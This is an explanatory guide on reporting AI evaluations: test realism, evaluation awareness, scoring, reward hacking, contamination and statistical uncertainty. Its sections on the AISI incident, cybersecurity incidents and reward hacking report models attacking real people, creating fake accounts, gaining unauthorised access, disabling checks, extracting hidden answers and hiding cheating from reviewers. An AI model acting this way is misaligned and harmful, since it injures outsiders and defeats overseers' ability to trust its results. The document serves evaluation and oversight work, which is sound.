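The cause may take longer to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they did a narrower investigation. A developer about to release a model should likewise publish the basic facts first, and say so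 if the cause is unknown.

### A completed autonomy table

In this invented test, a model tries to break into 40 closed networks of three computers each. It succeeds on 12, two of them after a hint, so its score without help is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The product offers internet access, memory and teams of agents that the test does not, so users might be able to do more with the model than either score suggests.

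| Item | Permitted in the test | What happened | Allowed by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any command on the three computers | Stayed on them in 37 runs; contacted public websites in 3 | Any command in folders the user selects |
| Accounts and credentials | One ordinary account on the first computer | Also gained administrator accounts on test computers, as the task intended | Any account the user connects |
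| Internet access | None | Available in 3 runs through the evaluators' configuration error; they fixed it and used repeat runs for the score | On by default |
| Length of run | 6 hours | Median 50 minutes; 5 runs reached the limit | 24 hours |
| Memory between runs | None | None found in the logs | Notes kept until the user deletes them |
| Hints and corrections | None | One hint in each of 2 runs, both successful | At any time |
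| Actions needing approval | None | No approvals requested | Deleting files and sending messages, unless the user turns approval off |
| Number of agents | One per network, with no communication | No communication found in the logs | Up to 8, which may communicate |
| Live supervision | Automated monitor, with a person on call | Monitor caught 1 of the 3 runs with internet access; staff found the others in the logs the next day | Automated monitor only |
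| Stopping rules | Success, end of budget, model gives up, or any outside contact | 1 run stopped for outside contact; 2 that should have stopped continued | User stops it, or it reaches a spending limit |

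## Describing how closely the test resembled real use

A test can be much easier or harder than a real attack even when the model has all the freedom an attacker would give it. The 40 closed networks in the example above form a small cyber range, a set of simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Each network has three computers and no defenders, and the evaluators have made sure there is a way in. A hospital's network might have thousands of computers, a security team, and no flaw that the model could find.

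A report should describe each important gap between the test and real use, and whether the evaluators think it makes the score too high or too low, because the direction affects what readers can conclude. Calling the test "realistic" or "simplified" tells them very little. If a model is tested on undefended networks, a failure is more reassuring because the model would probably fail against defenders too, and a success is less alarming. A missing tool has the opposite effect. The model may have failed only because it lacked something that any attacker would have, and if it succeeded anyway, a real attacker could probably do better.

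### The dimensions of realism

Tests can differ from real use in at least eight ways, each of which can raise or lower the score. The examples below come from cyber ranges and written questions about laboratory work.

| Dimension | Score too high | Score too low | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The test covers one step, but the claim is about a whole attack | Only a complete break-in counts, though a partial one could do harm | The stages covered, and what counts as success |
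| Starting information | A laboratory question includes details that a novice would not think to mention | A real attacker would have inside knowledge that the model lacks | Everything the model knew at the start |
| Tools | The model has specialist software that the attacker could not get | The model has no internet access, but the attacker would | Differences from the attacker's likely tools |
| Scale and disorder | Three tidy computers leave little to search | A small, new network has few forgotten accounts to exploit | The number of machines and files, and how many are irrelevant |
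| Active defenders | Nobody responds to alarms | A defender checks every action, which few companies could afford | Who or what defended the system, and how |
| Responses of people | Simulated employees believe every message | Simulated employees never reply | Who played the people, and with what instructions |
| Time pressure | There is no deadline, though a company might fix the flaw within days | The model has six hours, though an attacker has months | The time limit, and the time available in a real case |
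| Consequences of failure | The model can crash a server and start again | One mistake ends the run, though an attacker could move to another target | The number of retries and the cost of a mistake |

The effect of disorder is especially hard to judge because a large, neglected network takes longer to search but also offers more outdated software to attack. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks of paid digital work that differ in how disordered their files are. GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, while APEX-Agents also includes duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. In February 2026, graders judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%.

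The clutter may explain some of that difference, but APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, gave the models 79 tools, and used a different scoring method. To measure the effect of the clutter, evaluators should run the same tasks in a tidy version and a messy one.

Realistic tasks can also come with unrealistic limits. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. In the first evaluations, models had one hour in total and little of the relevant software, so their scores were probably too low. The team later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, which suggests that the restrictions had not been the main reason for the low scores. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8% with a stronger harness, according to the Center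 for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

A cyber range without defenders can provide some evidence of how a model would fare against them. Evaluators could install the detection software that companies use, let the model continue after an alarm, and report when it first set one off. If the model broke into 12 networks but set off an alarm within a minute on 11 of them, it would be a much smaller threat to a company whose staff respond quickly. This method probably makes the model look easier to detect than it is, since it might have been stealthier if its instructions had mentioned monitoring.

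Simulated people need a similar check. Suppose the model has to trick an employee into revealing a password, and a second AI model plays the employee. The score will be too high if the second model gives the password to anyone who asks politely, and too low if its training has made it suspicious of all such requests. The report should include the simulated employee's instructions, and evaluators could compare its replies with those of real staff in a company's security exercises.

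Most tests differ from real use in some ways that raise the score and others that lower it. Our cyber range has no defenders, which raises the score, and no internet access, which lowers it. The evaluators cannot tell which effect is larger without further tests, so they should not describe the range as conservative overall.

### From written questions to a real laboratory

Evaluators can also test directly whether a test score predicts performance in real use. By mid-2025, leading models matched or beat experts on many written questions about laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models of that generation helped novices in a real laboratory.

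The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. After everyone received four hours of training in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

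Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The team's preregistered main outcome was success on all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than 2.5. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it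 the higher success rate.

"No significant difference" is a much weaker finding than "no difference". Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves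 less weight than the registered outcome, but it is still reasonable evidence that these models did not make typical novices several times more likely to succeed at such tasks.

Written tests may have overstated the models' usefulness because the experts who write the questions know which details to include and can spot a bad answer. A novice may be unable to do either. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

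The trial also differed from real use. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. These conditions raised the success rates above what real attackers would achieve. Participants also had no outside help and could not study at home, which lowered the rates. The effect on the difference between the groups is harder to predict. For example, if AI helps most with finding suppliers and setting up a laboratory, the trial would have missed much of the benefit.

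Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected a larger effect. In a companion survey, they predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Developers should keep this in mind when they rely on experts to estimate how much a model would help an attacker, as Anthropic does for novel weapons.

A developer should not use the trial to argue that a current model is safe, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. But if a developer treats a high score on written questions as a measure of practical help, the trial does justify asking what evidence connects the two.

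### Equal benchmark scores, different results at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made a similar comparison for office work. It combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and also tests models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as planning a research project and designing a graphic. They graded the models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October test covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index.

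In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported results for the successors to those models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two were about level on the index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task.

A reader who saw only the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to Epoch. But there were so few tasks that a couple of unusual results could account for much of the 17-point gap, and the tasks and standards all came from one organisation. The comparison is good evidence that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in practical ability, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

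A short benchmark question can miss failures like one from the October test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Each step might have looked competent on its own, but an employee would have had to notice the faulty setup and start again.

The right standard also depends on the threat model. Kelly Hong and colleagues count a task scored at 65% as failed because someone would have to find and fix the mistakes. A criminal who sends thousands of fraudulent emails can tolerate many bad ones, but a single wrong step could ruin an attempt to make a pathogen. A report should therefore explain how good the model's work must be to cause the harm, and whether the attacker could correct its mistakes.

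### What gives a test away

A test may also be unrealistic in ways the model can detect. The company might be called "Example Corp", every file might date from the same minute, or an administrator's password might be left where a misbehaving model would find it. The wording may resemble a published benchmark's. Some tests are openly exercises, such as hacking challenges in which the model has to find a "flag", a hidden string that proves it succeeded.

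A model's awareness that it is being tested often has little effect on its score in a capability test, because it may perform just as well as it would in real use. The main risk is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which matters most when a developer wants to use a low score to rule out a capability.

In a behaviour test, a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model might obey the rules because it expects someone to read the transcript, or it might attack a person it would otherwise leave alone because it assumes the person is fictional.

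### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluators usually read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and grade how strong those signs are. A report should give the grading criteria, because a passing thought that "this may be a test" is much weaker than a firm conclusion. It should also give the rate of suspicion in comparison cases, because without them readers cannot tell whether the test itself caused the suspicion.

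Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, in which high scores might block the model's release, included comparison cases. The model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 52% of samples, while OpenAI reports 0% in the comparison cases. This suggests that the model recognized the test more from the threat to its release than from the questions themselves.

GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test and scored 99.6% in another, so it must have answered nearly everything correctly whether or not it showed signs of awareness. This is good evidence that it did not sandbag in those versions. The result cannot show how the model would behave if it were convinced that the threat was real. It may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty.

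The model may also have suspected a test in some of the remaining 48% of samples, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Its reasoning may be turned off, or it may leave out thoughts that do not affect its next step. Training might also teach it to stop mentioning tests without making it any less able to recognise them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A falling rate of stated awareness could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the models have become less likely to mention their suspicions.

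AISI also found that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility is different from believing it, and a model that considers it in almost every test may also do so in ordinary use. If so, its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Developers could check this by measuring how often the model considers the same possibility in real use, where privacy rules allow.

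Such a high rate leaves very few samples in which the model shows no suspicion. If a test found no misbehaviour in 1,000 samples, but the model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 40 samples would remain. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of misbehaviour when the model shows no suspicion could still be as high as about 7%, compared with a limit of about 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 samples. Giving only the 0.3% figure could make the model look far safer than the evidence allows, so a report should give separate results for samples with and without signs of awareness.

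Other methods do not rely on the model's own statements. Evaluators can remove suspected clues, such as the implausible company name, and see whether behaviour changes. To look for sandbagging, they can compare scores on dangerous tasks with scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills, or train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. A large unexplained gap or rise would suggest hidden ability. A report should not treat any of these checks as proof that a model is unaware of a test.

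### The UK AI Security Institute's incident and replay

An incident at AISI in July 2026 raised the question of whether a model's belief that it is in a test can excuse what it does. AISI had instructed several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discloses that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

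In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that during the run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". This may be because it thought they were part of the test. If so, the incident is much weaker evidence about how the model treats people it believes to be real.

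Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, who carried out that investigation for AISI, examined this explanation by recreating the scenario in simulations. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

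These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because of an honest mistake. If it had, correcting its belief about the target should have reduced the attacks. An important weakness is that the replays were themselves simulations, so the model may have correctly doubted the statement that the target was real. Its answers to direct questions make this less likely but do not rule it out, because a model may assume one thing during a task and give a different answer when asked.

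Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice, partly because a model that wrongly decides its targets are fictional could make the same mistake in ordinary use. Good behaviour deserves more caution when the model suspects a test, since it may have behaved well because of that suspicion.

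The same problem affects the comparison with newer models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement, though both could be true. A report on a newer model should give the attack rate among runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test, and the number of such runs. If that rate has also fallen, better training becomes the more likely explanation, though the model may still have suspected a test without saying so.

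### Weighing realism against safety and cost

AISI had provided internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

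The tighter controls were justified, but they may lower scores. A model that cannot look up a software manual might fail a task that an attacker could complete with the same model. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting offline copies of manuals, websites and software packages inside the closed network. Their report should list what they blocked and what they provided instead. It should also warn readers not to compare scores from before and after such a change.

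Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not protect outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These models had much better reason to think the systems were simulated than Mythos 5 had in AISI's replays. A report should therefore quote what the evaluators told the model about its surroundings and state whether it was true.

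A report that says "we found no harm to outsiders" should also state how many records the evaluators searched, by what method, and which ones they left out. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any other case of similar or greater severity. If a model did reach outsiders, the report should also state whether the evaluators notified them, as Anthropic did.

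The most realistic tests may be too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory for eight weeks and published their results almost six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended. Epoch's tests on its own work are cheaper, but people still have to grade the results.

A developer could reasonably run a realistic study once a year and use cheaper tests for the models in between. Reports on those models should give the date of the last realistic study, the model tested, and the reasons for thinking the result still applies. Those reasons weaken as models become more capable. If a new model scores far higher on the cheaper tests than the studied model did, a finding that the older model gave novices little help offers almost no reassurance about the new one.

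## Reporting how results were scored and which scores were wrong

Even a realistic test gives a misleading result if its scorer passes bad work or fails good work. Evaluators can compare a model's response with an answer key, run a program that checks it, or have people or another AI model grade it. A report should name the method used for each test, because each method requires different evidence that the scores are right.

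### Keys, programs, people and models as scorers

Comparing answers with a key takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But the key may contain errors, and a strict comparison can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses different units. A report should explain who wrote the key, who checked it, and what happened to ambiguous questions. In a fictional example by McCaslin and colleagues, two microbiologists write the grading criteria, two others check them independently, and the team discards the five questions on which they disagree. The number discarded matters because those questions may be the hardest ones.

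A program can check work that is too long or varied for an answer key, for example by running tests on code a model has written, but it checks only what its designers thought of. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples of scores that were too low and too high. Overly strict limits on acceptable answers caused CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. A report should describe what the program checks and how its designers tested it. Black and colleagues require tests of any custom scorer, along with a log showing that a person or a leading model can complete at least one task.

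Open-ended work often needs human graders. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of graders, their qualifications, recruitment and training, how many of them graded each answer, how they settled disagreements, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. Graders who know that a model did the work may judge it more harshly, or more generously, than a colleague's. This could matter in an example from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful.

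A report should also state how often the graders agreed, preferably with a statistic that corrects for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on about 82% of them. If graders with the same pass rate agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

When an AI model grades the answers, readers need to know which model it was, how the evaluators modified and prompted it, and whether they combined several grades for each answer. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders can favour models from their own family, so a developer that uses a grader from the same family as its model should test for this bias.

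The best check is to have experts grade a random sample of the same answers. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automatic grader's. Rank correlation measures only how similarly the grader and the experts order the answers. If the grader gave every answer ten points more than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be too high. A report should therefore also give the average difference between the grades or, for pass/fail scoring, how often the grader passed work that the experts failed and failed work that they passed. Black and colleagues recommend using model graders only to compare an answer with a known correct one, because models' numerical ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

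### Reward hacking and METR's estimate for GPT-5.4

Reward hacking is possible because a scorer rarely checks everything the evaluators care about. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found clear cases when it searched its old test records in 2025. In one hacking test, models had to exploit a specified software flaw to make a server unresponsive, but the scorer checked only whether the server stopped responding. GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data. In a coding test, o4-mini had to fix a bug that caused an internal check to fail, but it disabled the check instead. Successful shortcuts like these make a capability score too high.

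METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how large the effect can be. METR normally runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. METR fits a curve to the corrected results to estimate the model's time horizon.

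According to OpenAI, disqualifying successes that came from reward hacking cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Newsroom America reports that time horizons in METR's original plot double every four months. At that rate, the difference equals more than four months of progress.

A report should show both figures. The 13-hour estimate counts shortcuts as successes, and readers who see only the 6-hour estimate can't tell how much it depends on the reviewers' judgement. A reader who thinks the reviewers were too strict in some cases would expect the answer to lie between the two. The gap is also evidence about the model's behaviour, since the model took shortcuts often enough to double its apparent time horizon.

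OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluators disqualified and why. Its own summary of the GPT-5.4 case gives the two estimates but not the number of disqualified runs or the shortcuts involved. With those details, readers could tell whether the correction came from one badly designed task or from many.

### How exclusion rules can bias a result

After reviewers confirm a shortcut, they must decide what to do with the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

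| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Dropping such attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are especially informative about a model this capable. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR was right to publish all three figures, because the 11.3-hour estimate alone would have looked far more certain than it was.

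METR's standard rule guards against exaggerating progress, but it is not a cautious way to decide whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose our model passed 12 of 40 tasks, 4 of them by a shortcut. Its score is 30% if the shortcuts count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 22% if the evaluators drop those tasks. A developer with a rule-out threshold of 25% could clear the model by choosing either lower figure. It would be better to close the loophole and rerun the 4 tasks. If the model then solved 3 of them, its score would be 27.5%, and the developer could not rule out the capability.

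### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. AISI's definition, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026), also covers out-of-scope actions that a model takes as a shortcut to a goal, whether or not they raise its score. Cheating rates based on these two definitions are not directly comparable.

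Reports should count attempts to cheat separately from successes, because failed attempts are evidence about a model's behaviour but do not inflate its capability score. All five models in an AISI study of hacking tests tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI believes that no model got away with cheating in its published capability results, because staff review the transcripts by hand. CAISI likewise found that models often tried to guess the hidden string in one set of hacking exercises but never succeeded.

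Some people object that evaluators should not dictate how a model succeeds. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed if the setup changed slightly. The objection is stronger for some shortcuts than for others. GPT-4o's flood of random data would satisfy an attacker who wants to take a server offline, so that run is relevant to a claim about disruption, though not to one about exploiting software flaws. An answer file that the evaluators left behind by mistake has no equivalent on a real target. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the shortcut would exist in the situation the claim is about.

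The evaluators' own rules can cause wrong scores. CAISI's instructions for the server test forbade models to look up any additional information about the flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software's source code, as human researchers often do. Strict enforcement would have failed models for legitimate work. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow source code inspection and added another requiring models to use the specified flaw. A report should quote the rules the model received and state whether the evaluators changed them, or their definition of cheating, after seeing the results. Otherwise, evaluators who hope for a low score could keep finding new reasons to disqualify successes.

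Clear instructions help reviewers, but they do not reliably stop models from cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used two AI judges to label the results. More than half of the judgements classed the final solution as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Because the tasks were designed to tempt models, these rates do not show how often models cheat in ordinary tests. A low rate on such a test does not prove that a model is honest either. *CheatBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, warns that a low score shows only that the model did not take the planted opportunities.

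### Contamination before and during the test

Contamination also raises scores, because the model can recall or copy an answer that it was supposed to work out. Copying during a test often leaves a trace. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by finding a published solution online, and one in which o3 did. On coding tasks based on old software bugs, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. This kind of copying can occur even if the evaluators wrote the test after the model finished training.

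To prevent such lookups, CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its hacking tests allow software installation and access to approved websites. Blocking the internet does not help if the answer is already inside the test environment. In one of CAISI's exercises, models found the hidden string in a configuration file.

Contamination in training data is harder to detect, because a model that has memorised an answer may produce a transcript that looks like ordinary competent work. Evaluators have several imperfect checks:

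- They can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the test's files and search for it in training data. Black and colleagues require one. The search will miss copies of the questions that people have shared without the string.
- They can keep some tasks private and compare the scores. SecureBio does this regularly. If a model scored 60% on shared tasks and 45% on equally difficult private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.
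- They can ask the model for details of a task before showing them to it, as OpenAI suggests. A correct reply is strong evidence of contamination, but a wrong one does not rule it out.

The report should state whether the tasks or answers were public, which contamination checks the evaluators ran, and how many tasks were affected, and give the score with and without those tasks. SecureBio limits future contamination by withholding solutions from developers and giving them only summary scores, so that they cannot optimise for particular tasks.

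### Broken tasks

A broken task may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous instructions, missing files or an unreliable tool. It usually makes the score too low, because a capable model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. It can also raise the score, for example if the files include the answer.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for broken tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, using results from 13 models. They first examined tasks that almost no model could solve, especially those on which more capable models did relatively worse. They then gave AI judges the instructions, the transcript and the official answer, but not the recorded score, and asked whether the model deserved a pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had inconsistent policies, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without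 those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The doubling does not by itself show that the discarded tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that models consistently solved fewer than 2% of those tasks, and removing any 25 tasks that models almost never solve would have roughly doubled the score, even if nothing was wrong with them. Only the faults themselves can justify removing the tasks, so a report should describe those faults. The search was also better suited to finding unfairly hard tasks than unfairly easy ones. Evaluators who check only failures for faults will push the score up, and checking only successes for shortcuts will push it down.

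Broken tasks can also provoke misbehaviour. AISI once gave a model a misconfigured hacking task that was impossible to solve. According to CyberScoop, the model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A report on such a run should disclose that the task was impossible, since the model might not have behaved that way on a task it could solve.

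### Reporting the transcript review

Most of these problems are found only when someone reads the transcripts, so a report should give more detail than "we reviewed transcripts for cheating." It should state how many transcripts there were, how many of them people read, how those people chose which to read, and who they were, including whether they worked for the developer. If AI models helped, the report should name them and explain what they were used to find and how people checked their output.

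How evaluators select runs for review determines what the review can show. To find out whether shortcuts inflated a score, they should start with the successful runs. They should check failed runs for refusals and faulty tools, two problems highlighted in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI case study. They can estimate how common a problem is from a random sample of all runs, but such a sample can easily miss rare problems.

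With AI reviewers, evaluators can search every transcript. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, combining the judgements of several models, and giving the reviewers the intended solution so they can recognise an unusual one. The reviewers should examine what the tested model did as well as what it wrote about its plans, because in AISI's study models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

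People also need to read some of the transcripts that the AI reviewer did not flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, checked a sample of flagged transcripts by hand. This shows how often a flag is correct, but not how many cases the AI missed. Suppose a model has 400 successful runs, an AI reviewer flags 30, and people confirm that 20 of those used shortcuts. They then read a random 74 of the 370 unflagged runs and find 2 more. That suggests about 10 missed cases among the unflagged runs, so correcting only the 20 confirmed scores would leave about a third of the wrong scores uncorrected.

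Publishing transcripts lets outsiders find problems the evaluators missed. After SWE-bench users discovered that models could find later fixes in a project's version history, published transcripts allowed them to assess the effect on earlier results. When transcripts are too sensitive to publish, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

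## Reporting uncertainty and making the result repeatable

Even when every score is correct, a second run of the same test will probably give a slightly different result. A report should state how large that difference is likely to be and give enough detail for others to check. "Reproducible" can mean that the same team gets the result again, that outsiders get it with the same materials, or that a differently built test supports the same conclusion.

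A result can pass some of these checks and still be wrong. If a broken tool in the harness makes a model fail, the evaluators will get the same low score every time they run the test, and so will outsiders who use the same code. Only a test built differently is likely to reveal the fault.

A different test may also support only part of a conclusion. METR found that time horizons grow exponentially in several fields besides software, but that the horizons themselves differ between fields. These results support the finding of rapid growth, but a figure such as "five hours" applies only to METR's software tasks.

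Each check requires the evaluators to keep or share different things:

| | Same team repeats the test | Outsiders use the same materials | Outsiders build a different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Version number, with a list of changes | The tasks, or a secure place to run them | What the tasks represent, and how the evaluators chose them |
| Code and harness | A stored copy of the exact version | The same copy, with instructions | The tools and budget the model had |
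| Model version | A stored snapshot | Access to that snapshot | Access to that snapshot, if the claim is about one model |
| Settings | Complete record | Complete record | Those likely to affect the conclusion |
| Logs | Complete | Complete, or open to a reviewer | Examples of successes and failures |
| Grader | Version and instructions | The grader itself and the answer key | The definition of success |
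| Number of runs | Result of every attempt | Result of every attempt | Score, number of runs and uncertainty |

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a 2024 review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results.

### The standard error

Suppose evaluators run a model several times on each of *n* tasks. They first calculate a success rate for each task, so a task that the model solves in 3 of 5 attempts gets 0.6. The mean score is the average of these *n* rates. Their standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely they are spread around the mean:

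*s* = √[sum of (task's success rate − mean score)² / (*n* − 1)]

standard error = *s* / √*n*

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. If the evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of similar tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

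The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so evaluators need four times as many tasks to halve it. For a score near 50%, with one attempt per task, the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points either side with 40 tasks and about 5 points with 400. Evaluators should calculate this width before the test, because 40 tasks may be too few to detect the difference they care about.

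Running each task more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks. Suppose a model attempts each of 40 tasks 10 times, and passes the same 12 every time and fails the other 28 every time. If the evaluators treated these as 400 independent results, they would calculate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The correct figure is about 7, because the nine repeat attempts at each task add no information about how the model would do on a 41st task.

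Miller separates the two sources of variation. If *V* is the variance of the model's true success rates across tasks, *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task, and *K* is the number of attempts per task, then:

(standard error)² = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

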